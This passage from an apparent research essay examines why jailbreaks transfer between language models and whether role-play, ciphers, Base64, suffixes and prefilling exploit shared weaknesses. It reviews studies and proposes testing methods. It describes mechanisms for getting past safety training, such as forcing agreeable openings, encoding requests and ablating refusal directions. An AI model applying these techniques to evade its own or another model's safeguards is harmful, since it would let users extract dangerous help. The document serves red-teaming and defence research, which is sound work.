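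A failure can have a lasting cause and still be very narrow. Suppose models A and B both learned from the same web page, where one odd sentence comes just before instructions for picking a lock. That exact sentence might get the instructions out of both models, while every rewording fails on both. The tester still has to vary the prompt and the request to find out how broad a failure the shared cause produces.

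### Attacks that people adjusted for both models

The argument assumes that nobody developed the attack for model B, which is often hard to establish. A search program can look for a suffix that works on several models at once, and a person can try an idea on one model and improve it on the next.

This problem affects the largest recent test of transfer, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used attacks from a public competition. The models worked as agents that read emails, edited code or operated web pages for a user, and the 464 participants hid instructions in that material. An attack succeeded if the model did something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of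 model and scenario, on all 13 models and two new ones.

Participants could switch between models, so an attack that the researchers recorded under one model may draw heavily on what the participant learned from attacking another. One participant submitted 63 successful attacks, all small variations on one template, which together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. This is good evidence that many models share a weakness. It doesn't show that an attack made for one model also worked on another, because the participant could see what worked on each.

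The re-run included the model on which each attack had first succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate at 2.5%, or about 67 of the 2,679 attacks. But 44 of the 2,679 had first succeeded on Opus itself, and at least half of those worked on it again. Attacks that had first succeeded on other models therefore worked on Opus at most 1.7% of the time.

### Models that are easy to break

Even if nobody adjusted the attack for B, it may have worked only because B refuses very little. The simplest check is again to send B the same requests without the attack and subtract that success rate from the rate with the attack, as Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) do in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

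This check misses models that refuse direct requests but can be broken by almost any attack. Saferpaca 7B, one of the models Meade and colleagues tested, gave harmful answers to only 2% of direct requests on average, yet suffixes worked on it readily, including those made for other models. A better comparison is how often other attacks of similar quality work on B. In the competition re-run, that rate was 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% for Opus 4.5.

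These rates give a rough idea of how much a transferred attack shows. Suppose that an attack always works on B if A and B share the weakness it exploits, and otherwise works at B's usual rate $q$. One success on B then multiplies the odds of a shared weakness by

$$\frac{1}{q}$$

That is less than a doubling for Qwen3 VL and a factor of 40 for Opus 4.5. The calculation is crude because some of the attacks behind the usual rate also exploit shared weaknesses. Still, a success on Opus is much better evidence than one on Qwen.

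*JailBound* (2026) shows how much the success rate of transferred attacks depends on the target model. Its attacks, all made on Qwen2.5 14B, worked 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.9% on Gemma 3 9B. Testing only Gemma would make the weakness seem much more widely shared than testing only Claude would.

### Attacks found on strong models work more widely

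If success on a weak model shows little, it helps to know which model the attack came from. Dziemian and colleagues found a marked asymmetry:

| Model on which the attacks first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% on re-running | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every other model |
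| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the strongest models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. That may be right, but the same asymmetry could appear if all the attacks used one weakness and differed only in how well they used it. If each attack has a strength and each model a resistance, as in the explanation of suffixes that work on many requests, an attack strong enough for Opus will work on nearly every other model, while most attacks that work on Qwen will fail on Opus.

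The 44 attacks from Opus succeeded on the other models at rates of 44–81%, which is about what one would expect on this simpler account. The researchers ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed on a second try even on the model they came from, so success rates near 100% would be unlikely.

Attacks from Opus might also do well on other models because of the scenarios they came from. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and those were probably easier to attack. The re-run kept each attack in its original scenario, so the 44 attacks had an advantage on every model. A fairer test would compare attacks from Opus and Qwen within the same scenarios. With only 44 attacks, each success rate also has a margin of error of 12 to 15 percentage points.

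Two studies of other kinds of attack also suggest that transfer depends partly on the model an attack was developed against. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that attacks found on an open model with 70 billion parameters worked on one with 8 billion 92% of the time within four tries, while attacks found on smaller models were much less successful on the largest. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes a program trained to carry out attacks over several turns. When trained against Qwen2.5 7B, it succeeded 91% of the time on that model but 42% on models from other families. Training against stronger models improved its success on other models.

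Because of this asymmetry, the direction of transfer matters. When an attack found on a weak model also works on a strong one, a shared weakness is a likely explanation, because few such attacks succeed. An attack that transfers from a strong model to a weak one may simply be a strong attack. An attack that works on a weak model but fails on all the strong ones could still exploit a broad weakness in the weak model. The researchers published 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen but on none of the closed models. These may be examples, since Qwen failed against 53% of all the attacks in the re-run.

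### What two models can share

An influential explanation for why models from different companies can have the same weakness comes from image recognition. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers rely partly on fragile features, which are patterns that help predict what is in a photograph but that a tiny alteration can change. Different classifiers trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, so an alteration that fools one will often fool another.

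To test this, they altered photographs very slightly so that a classifier mistook a dog for a cat, for example, and then labelled the altered picture "cat". They trained a new classifier only on such pictures. Nearly all the labels were wrong to a person, yet the new classifier recognised unaltered photographs much better than chance. It could have learned this only from the faint patterns in the alterations, so those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats. Types of classifier that learned more from the altered pictures were also easier to fool with attacks designed for another classifier.

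Language models may share features in a similar way. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for evidence of this in 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent each of the 10,329 resulting prompts to every model ten times. A judge scored each answer from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (fully helpful). A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of its ten answers, and the prompt succeeded if its best answer scored at least 0.5.

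They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the measure wouldn't depend directly on how the models refuse. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the most similar activations in the same model. If $G_A$ is the set of all such neighbouring pairs in model A, and $G_B$ the set in model B, the similarity of the two models is

$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

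It is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none.

The researchers tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another, for all 380 pairs of models (counting each direction separately). The prediction was never poor when the two models were very similar. It was also good for some dissimilar pairs, probably because certain jailbreak methods work on almost any model and others on almost none. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion weights.

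### Models trained on another model's answers

Companies often train one model on another's answers, a process called distillation. If an attack works on both model A and model B, B may fail because it learned from A's answers. The two models then share a weakness, but they aren't independent examples of it.

Angell and colleagues used distillation to test whether similarity causes transfer. They trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher than before. The same happened with two other pairs of models and with new suffixes made specifically for the student.

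The student never saw how the teacher answered a harmful request, so it can't have just copied the teacher's mistakes. More likely, training on harmless answers made the student process text more like the teacher, and the jailbreaks exploit something in that processing. Training another copy of the student on a third model's answers would test whether any extra training has this effect. An attacker can build a useful practice target from the teacher's ordinary answers, and refusing harmful requests would not prevent this.

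A student model can learn to refuse from its teacher's answers without acquiring the teacher's resistance to attack. Meade and colleagues trained a basic version of Llama 2 7B on the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat, which had learned to refuse from people's judgements of better and worse answers. The student gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of direct requests. But within the first few steps, a search found suffixes that worked on the student, while the teacher was much harder to break.

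In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on the same answers can matter more than belonging to the same model family for whether an attack works on other models. Their attack wastes a company's computing power by making a model write extremely long answers, so it isn't a jailbreak. They made the prompts for a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its reasoning model R1. Four other Llama-based models without that training kept their answers below 800 tokens, while R1 itself and Qwen models trained on its answers frequently wrote more than 4,096.

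This suggests that the weakness came from the R1 answers and not from Llama. However, models trained on those answers also learn to write out long reasoning for ordinary questions, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with the attack. Comparing each model's answers to attack prompts with its answers to ordinary prompts would show how large that part is. Either way, the family name was a poor guide to which models would fail. A developer who wants to know where else a weakness might occur should look at which models share training data as well as which share a name.

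### From one version to the next

Two versions of one company's model usually share much of their data and training method, so they are likely to share weaknesses too. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to *Security Stress Test*, V4-Pro refused every direct request, but the old jailbreak succeeded 100% of the time. FAR.AI concludes that DeepSeek had not fixed the known vulnerability.

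That is probably right in practice, since anyone could still use the published attack. It's less clear that the new model inherited a particular flaw from the old one. FAR.AI also developed two other attacks, in 45 minutes and 150 minutes, and both succeeded 99.6% of the time. A model that is vulnerable to every attack will also be vulnerable to its predecessor's jailbreaks, whatever their cause. The old jailbreak would be stronger evidence of inheritance if V4-Pro had resisted the other two attacks.

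When an old attack stops working on a new version, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or further training may have changed the model just enough to spoil that one attack. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) saw an attack lose most of its effect after further training. They used a search program to make a jailbreak picture for a model that accepts both pictures and text and had gone through its training data once. With that picture, the model's answers scored about 87.5% on a scale of how harmful and helpful they were. After two more passes through the same data, the score with the same picture was only about 40%, close to the 30% or so without an attack.

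None of the extra training was meant to make the model safer. A new search would probably have found a picture that worked, because the researchers' searches succeeded on every model they attacked. The failed attack was therefore not evidence that the model was harder to attack, and the same is true of the old suffixes that mostly failed on GPT-4o.

The competition re-run has the same problem. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But participants had been able to practise on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the 45% includes attacks that had first succeeded on that model. Neither was true of Gemini 3 Pro, so its rate would probably have been somewhat lower even if it were no more secure.

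### Broad weaknesses that do not transfer

Xu and colleagues propose two measures of transfer. Their transfer ratio divides an attack's success rate on the target model by its rate on the model it came from. Their concentration index shows whether the success is spread over many models or limited to a few. If $\alpha_i$ is the success rate on model $i$, the index is

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2$$

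An attack that works equally well on eight models has a concentration score of 1/8, and one that works on only one model has a score of 1. Xu and colleagues suggest that high concentration and low transfer indicate "more isolated and easier-to-mitigate weaknesses".

If an attack fails on other models, the weakness it exploits may well be limited to one model, but that doesn't make it narrow within that model or easy to fix. A picture that Schaeffer and colleagues made for one model worked there with many harmful requests, including ones not used in the search for the picture. It had practically no effect on other models, even those with the same language model or image-processing part. Pictures made for eight models at once worked on all eight and on none outside the group. By Xu and colleagues' measures, a picture made for one model would count as about as isolated as an attack can be, although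 it is universal in the sense of working on many requests.

The search, by contrast, broke every model within 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. The models therefore had a similar weakness to pictures, but breaking each one took a different picture. The researchers could make pictures transfer only between near-identical models. When they attacked eight models closely related to a target together, the resulting picture usually worked almost perfectly on the target as well.

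Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Text goes through each model's own process of turning words into activations, whereas a picture acts more like a direct change to the activations. They illustrate the difference with two simple networks that always give the same output but represent their inputs differently. If $\phi(x)$ is the first network's internal representation of input $x$, and $w$ is the set of weights that turns it into an output, then

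$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The second network uses a rotated version of $\phi(x)$ and adjusts $w$ to match, so every output stays the same. Changing the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$ therefore affects both networks equally, and an attack on the input transfers perfectly. But adding a fixed $\delta$ to the internal representation pushes the two networks in different directions. If the rotation is random and the representation has $H$ dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

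$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, that is a little over 1%, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction. Two networks with exactly the same behaviour, and so the same weaknesses to changes in their input, would still appear unrelated in this kind of transfer test.

Real models are never exact rotations of each other, but the experiments fit the theory. Gupta and colleagues made text suffixes for pairs of models from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had used, then tested them on 14 other models. A single suffix could work on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the model, and some worked as well on new models as on the two they were made for. So at least some of these models shared a weakness to text attacks that the picture attacks had not revealed.

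Even text attacks often fail to transfer. In tests on 13 open models, Meade and colleagues found that suffixes made for Vicuna and Guanaco had, on average, no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B or Starling 7B. Suffixes also failed to transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2 Chat. These results are strong evidence that suffixes don't reliably work on every model.

The failed transfers are weaker evidence about what the two Llama models share, because the search had found little that could transfer. Suffixes made for Llama 2 13B Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average, so a tester can learn little from their failure on another model.

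The suffixes that did work show the same pattern as the pictures. Meade and colleagues used 25 requests to search for suffixes that worked on models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Against those models, the suffixes also worked for 25 new requests and for other lists of requests, including ones for hate speech, which the search had not covered. A tester who saw such a suffix fail on Llama 2 7B Chat and dismissed the suffix as an isolated failure would have overlooked a weakness that affects many subjects.

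The same goes for the alarm report. Even if the novel fails on every rival's model, the company's model will still explain how to disable alarms, open safes and steal cars to anyone who puts the request in a story. The rivals' refusals suggest that the cause is specific to the company's model, perhaps a gap in its refusal training, and that the company will have to find and fix it alone.

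## Whether different kinds of attack exploit the same weakness

Suppose the developer now writes the burglary requests in a simple cipher instead of setting them in a novel, and the model again explains how to disable the alarm. The cipher and the fictional framing may or may not work for the same reason. If one gap in the training lets both through, fixing it should stop both. If the cipher works for a different reason, the model will keep answering ciphered requests no matter how well it learns to refuse the fictional ones.

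Under the fourth condition in the definition of a weakness, the two attacks exploit the same weakness if some change to the model or its training would stop both and leave most other behaviour unchanged. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. Most of the debate is about why safety training falls short and what different attacks do to a model's activations.

### Two explanations for most jailbreaks

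*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two shortcomings of safety training. The first is called "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set the first two aims against the third. For example, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal would then be a very unlikely continuation of the text.

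The second shortcoming is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read from a much wider range of text than its examples of refusal cover. GPT-4, for instance, had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. It answered some harmful requests written in Base64 that it refused in English.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own safety work. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests when told to begin with an agreeable phrase, compared with 6% when told to begin with a plain greeting. Rules that forbade the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25% of the requests, and the same rules reversed worked on none. Encoding the requests in Base64 worked on 34%, but on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because that model couldn't read Base64.

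Competing objectives explain role-play and persuasion fairly well, and mismatched generalisation explains encoding. Suffixes fit either explanation. The search program looks for suffixes that make the model start its answer by agreeing, which suggests competing objectives, but the gibberish it produces is also unlike anything in the refusal examples, which suggests mismatched generalisation. The scheme is less useful for counting causes because the same attack can fit both explanations. Mismatched generalisation can explain every jailbreak after the fact, since any successful attack is one that the safety training didn't cover well enough.

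Combining attacks doesn't settle whether they exploit the same weakness either. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the agreeable opening worked on none of the requests, the rules against refusing on 16% and Base64 on 38%, while all three together worked on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses such combinations to test mismatched generalisation, on the theory that they take the model further from its training examples than any single attack does. That may be right, but three attacks on the same mechanism would also have a stronger effect than one.

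### Safety training that reaches only the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, make the best case for a single cause behind several kinds of attack. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

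$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 50% to 0.1% and leaves the second at 80%. The harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But anyone who can get the first token into the response will still get the rest 80% of the time.

Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening words of an answer matter by taking versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B that had no safety training and starting each answer with a few words of refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers to 330 requests fell from 69% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 85% to 1% on Gemma. A model can therefore seem safe after learning little more than to open with a refusal. The researchers also compared the two models with their safety-trained versions on harmful answers, and found that the probabilities assigned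 to each token differed most over the first few tokens.

If training protects only the opening tokens of an answer, several attacks work for the same reason. Prefilling, which some interfaces allow, lets a user write the beginning of the model's answer and so skips the protected tokens. A suffix added to the prompt makes an agreeing opening more likely. Unusual sampling settings raise the chance of drawing such an opening at random.

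Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, supplied as if the model had written them. They mixed in ordinary instructions so that the model would keep its other behaviour.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42% | 3% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57% | 5% |
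| Suffixes, first list of requests | 37% | 18% |
| Suffixes, second list | 66% | 19% |
| Sampling settings, first list | 55% | 11% |
| Sampling settings, second list | 84% | 1% |

One change in training weakened three kinds of attack while only slightly lowering the quality of ordinary answers, whose win rate on a standard comparison fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. This is good evidence that the attacks exploit the same weakness. The change weakened suffix attacks least, perhaps because suffixes do more than supply an opening, as the experiments that blocked their attention also suggested.

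The same idea applies to an attack that doesn't use prompts. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 89%. When Qi and colleagues ran that training with a penalty for changing the first five tokens of the model's answers, the rate reached only 5%.

Later work supports the link between depth and prefilling. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that, on average across three models, suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. The models trained this way also resisted prefilling better.

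None of this work tested role-play, persuasion or encoding. Shallow training could plausibly contribute to all three, and Wei and colleagues' results hint that it does for encoding. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9% of requests when only the request was in Base64, to 6% when only the answer was, and to 34% when both were. An answer in Base64 can't open with the usual words of refusal, so training that mostly shaped the opening words may have had less effect. Testing this would require running encoded attacks on a model with the deeper training.

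### Similar effects inside the model

Another way to compare attacks is to measure what they do to a model's activations. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tried 25 kinds of attack on four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each attack $j$ that worked well, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the activations for a request with the attack and for the same request without it:

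$$v_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{attack } j} - a_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs of attack vectors scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always score within 0.05 of zero, so the attacks have something in common.

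They also subtracted one attack's vector from the activations while the model processed other attacks that had previously succeeded. On average, 0% to 14% of these attacks still worked, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. The vector from gibberish suffixes stopped every attack in the test, including role-play, on all three models where they tried it. Adding the vectors while the model processed plain harmful requests often produced harmful answers.

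This looks like strong evidence for one weakness, but a good part of it may only reflect the outcome. Imagine that every jailbreak vector is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a separate part $u_j$ that has nothing to do with $c$ or with the other attacks. If the separate parts are equally long, the cosine similarity of any two vectors is

$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2}$$

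so a similarity of 0.5 means that the shared part makes up half of the squared length. All the attacks in the comparison turn refusals into answers. Just before the model writes its first word, its activations will therefore shift towards answering, whatever caused the shift. That alone could supply much of $c$.

Subtracting a vector changes the model's behaviour, so it provides more than correlational evidence. But it can counteract two kinds of attack even if they exploit different weaknesses, because it may make the model more likely to refuse requests in general. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found signs of this with a comparable edit to counteract role-play. The edit reduced harmful answers, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 87 on Gemma 2 9B.

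Ball and colleagues suggested a more specific shared mechanism, in which attacks weaken the model's internal sign that a request is harmful. Most attacks did weaken it, but those that weakened it most weren't the most successful, and on one model an attack that worked 97% of the time weakened it relatively little. The researchers are cautious about cause and effect. They also left out Base64 and a letter-substitution cipher, so their results provide little evidence about the developer's cipher.

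### Predicting which attacks succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 attack methods and ran them on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations at the end of a prompt to predict whether the attack will succeed. If all attacks worked by the same mechanism, a probe trained on some of them should also work on the rest.

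The probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model when tested only on attack methods included in their training. When Kirch and colleagues left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training and tested the probes on it, accuracy averaged between 41% and 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. Guessing would score 50%. The best results came from Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt.

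However, a probe can fail on a new attack even if that attack exploits the same weakness. Suppose the probe has learned to predict success whenever an internal score is above 5. If a new attack adds 3 to every prompt's score, the probe will get many prompts wrong, even though a higher score still means success is more likely. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

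The results also don't necessarily conflict with the similarity between the jailbreak vectors. The vectors compare requests with and without an attack, whereas the probes separate attacks that succeed from attacks that fail. All the attacks could push a model towards answering, while different factors determine whether each kind pushes hard enough to succeed. Still, a developer can't assume that a detector built on one kind of attack will recognise another. *Steering Beyond the Support* reports the same difficulty with defences that edit activations.

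*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) takes a middle position by treating new attacks as recombinations of a limited set of earlier skills. On that view, there are far fewer skills to defend against than published attacks. This fits the way red-teamers assemble jailbreaks from known parts. But attackers' skills don't necessarily match a model's weaknesses one to one, because two skills might exploit the same gap in training, and a single skill might depend on several parts of the model.

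A role-play attack may exploit more than one weakness. Chowdhury and colleagues divided role-play prompts into a persona, a fictional scenario and closing instructions about the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the outputs of individual components with the outputs recorded when one part of the prompt was missing. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) in one layer did the most to undo the scenario's effect, cutting harmful answers by 56 percentage points. The most effective replacement for the closing instructions was in a different kind of component five layers earlier, and it cut harmful answers by 33 points. The parts also reinforced each other. Across four models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful answers by 38 points on average.

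### Changing one thing and seeing which attacks stop

A decisive test is to change one internal mechanism, or one part of the training, and rerun every kind of attack. Suppose role-play and cipher attacks each succeed 60% of the time. If one change cuts the success rate of role-play to 5% but leaves the cipher at 58%, and another cuts the cipher to 4% but leaves role-play at 57%, the model has two weaknesses.

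The tester needs both results because the first change may have only made the model slightly more cautious. That could be enough to stop role-play but not the other attack if role-play had been succeeding by a narrower margin. If instead one change stops both attacks, the tester has to check that the model still answers harmless requests and that a random change of the same size is less effective. The attackers should also get a chance to adapt their prompts to the change.

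Wei and colleagues' results include a rough version of this test. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the pattern of failures was quite different from GPT-4's:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% |

Base64 worked better than role-play on Claude but worse on the other model. If each attack had a single strength and each model a single resistance, the same attack would work better on both, so at least two things must differ between the models. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models also differ in many other respects. Claude refused even a harmless request inside the role-play prompts, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format, but whatever protected it against role-play did not protect it against Base64.

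Changing a model's internals directly allows more precise experiments. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, identified attention heads that attacks tend to suppress. When they suppressed eight of these heads in Llama 3 8B without any attack, the model answered 95% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, compared with only 4% when they suppressed random heads instead. Suppressing those heads is enough to override the model's refusals, but as Yin and colleagues point out, real attacks may also work in other ways. They pooled suffix attacks with several other methods, so their results can't show whether one kind of attack depends on these heads more than another. Restoring the heads during each kind of attack would help to show that.

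Some models may have no such convenient place to intervene. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling, reports that disabling the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B one at a time never reduced refusals, and neither did disabling a whole layer of them. A failed intervention on one component is therefore weak evidence about the attack. This doesn't contradict the result on Llama 3, where the researchers pushed eight heads at once in a chosen direction.

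The clearest contrast so far is between role-play and unusual spelling. With role-play, Chowdhury and colleagues found that activations at the request kept 75% to 80% of the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests. At the tokens where the answer begins, the difference fell to 9% to 14% of its usual strength when role-play had overcome a refusal, and to 26% to 30% when the model still refused. Restoring the missing difference at those tokens brought back refusals for every request in the best settings, but they chose these settings on the same requests, so that figure is probably too high. The models apparently detected the harm, but this had too little influence on the answer.

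Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, found a different problem when harmful requests used an unfamiliar spelling. Ten open models refused an average of 93% of harmful requests in Arabic script, but only 25% of the same requests in Latin letters. In 64% of cases the model answered about something else because it hadn't used the request's meaning, and it rarely gave a harmful answer. Yet the models could often recover that meaning. Qwen3 4B picked the right meaning from four similar options 79% of the time, but refused only 5% of the requests. When five models first converted each request to its normal spelling and then answered their own version, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and spelling.

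That step helps only when the model has failed to use the meaning of the request. A role-play prompt in plain English needs no conversion, and its harmfulness already shows up in the model's activations. So on these models, role-play and unfamiliar spelling probably interfere with different steps, even if the model doesn't refuse in either case.

Different spellings may not share a mechanism. Bin Safi removed the ordinary refusal direction while Gemma 2 9B processed respelled requests it would otherwise have refused. This undid all 17 refusals of Arabic in Latin letters, but only 12 of 41 refusals of English with digits in place of some letters. On Llama 3.2 3B, it undid none of the 46 refusals of the altered English. Removing a random direction had no effect in any of these tests. The samples are small, and they cover only requests the models still refused after respelling, not the attacks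 that succeeded. Still, the results suggest that a model can refuse similar requests in more than one way, so a defence that strengthens one refusal direction might protect against one spelling and not another.

### What remains untested on frontier models

The causal experiments mostly used open models with fewer than 30 billion weights, so the answer may differ for frontier models. A weakness can appear as models improve. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read Base64, but GPT-4 could. Gemma 3 27B, the largest of Bin Safi's models, made the most use of Arabic written in Latin letters. It refused 74% of those requests, but it also had the highest rate of specific harmful answers to them, 4%. A frontier model that reads nearly every spelling may fail to refuse some requests that a small model would fail to understand.

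Encoding also features prominently in attacks on frontier models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of them use ciphers. The researchers chose the 28 for variety, so this doesn't show how common ciphers are. But the two largest comparisons that support a shared weakness, the deeper training and the jailbreak vectors, both left out such ciphers. None of the causal experiments tested persuasion as a separate family of attacks.

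In a deployed product, two kinds of attack can also exploit different layers of protection. Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a classifier that can't read Base64 won't detect a harmful request written in it. A cipher might therefore get past the classifier, while role-play gets past the model's own safety training. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal the classifier's weakness.

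A company can test whether different attacks exploit the same weakness in its frontier model without locating any mechanism inside the model. It can train two copies that differ only in one set of examples, such as refusals of burglary requests set in fiction, and run role-play, cipher, persuasion and suffix attacks against both. If the copy trained on those examples refuses the fictional requests but still answers burglary requests in cipher, the cipher probably exploits a different weakness. The company would then train another copy on refusals of ciphered requests instead, to see whether it refuses those but still answers the fictional ones.

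## From a pile of failures to a described weakness

Suppose the developer now has 60 harmful answers from real users, on subjects from burglary to tax fraud. Varying every prompt in every possible way would take weeks. It's quicker to look for something that several failures have in common and check whether it predicts new ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the failures, along with similar prompts that the model refused.
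2. Group the failures that look alike.
3. State in words what each group shares.
4. Give each description to someone who hasn't seen the failures, and have them write new prompts that fit it. For each prompt they also write a matched control, which leaves out the described feature and changes nothing else.
5. Compare the failure rates on the new prompts and the controls.

A description counts as a weakness only if the model fails clearly more often on the new prompts than on the controls. Even then, the developer has to change the model to find out whether the failures share a cause.

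Step 1 includes refusals because failures alone don't give a rate. If half of all the prompts were in Portuguese, finding that half of the 60 failures are too doesn't suggest that the model is weaker in Portuguese. In step 4, a writer who had read the failures might copy a phrase from them that the description leaves out, and that phrase could be the real cause of the failures.

### Three descriptions and 600 prompts

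Suppose the staff come up with three descriptions and test each on 100 new prompts and 100 controls.

| Description | New prompts that failed | Controls that failed | 95% interval for the new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for help with a burglary as part of a story | 41% | 4% | 31–51% |
| Puts a harmful request after a long, harmless preamble | 6% | 4% | 2–13% |
| Ends a harmful request with a thank-you | 3% | 4% | 1–9% |

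The story description names a weakness. Its controls were the same burglary requests without the story, and they failed a tenth as often.

The result for long preambles could easily be chance. If both kinds of prompt had a true failure rate of 5%, the prompts with preambles would still fail at least two more times than the others in about 31% of such tests. A small effect is still possible, but reliably distinguishing a 6% failure rate from a 4% one would take about 1,900 prompts of each kind, which is only worth doing if the harm is serious.

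There is no sign that thank-yous matter. Perhaps one very polite user sent in 15 of the 60 reports.

The failures that suggested the two unsuccessful descriptions aren't necessarily isolated. They go back into the pile, where a different grouping may explain them.

The staff also have to settle each description before testing it. Suppose four of the six failed preamble prompts mention a bank. If the staff change the description to "a long preamble about a bank", they need new prompts to test it, because those four failures suggested the new wording. For the same reason, nobody should decide that a prompt doesn't fit the description after seeing the model refuse it.

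### CheckList

Researchers tested worded descriptions this way before chatbots were common. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that starts at step 3, so testers don't need a pile of failures. They go through a list of things any language program should handle, such as negation, names and typing errors, and write tests for each. Some tests are simple sentences with a known answer. Others change a sentence in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, or that should move it in a known direction.

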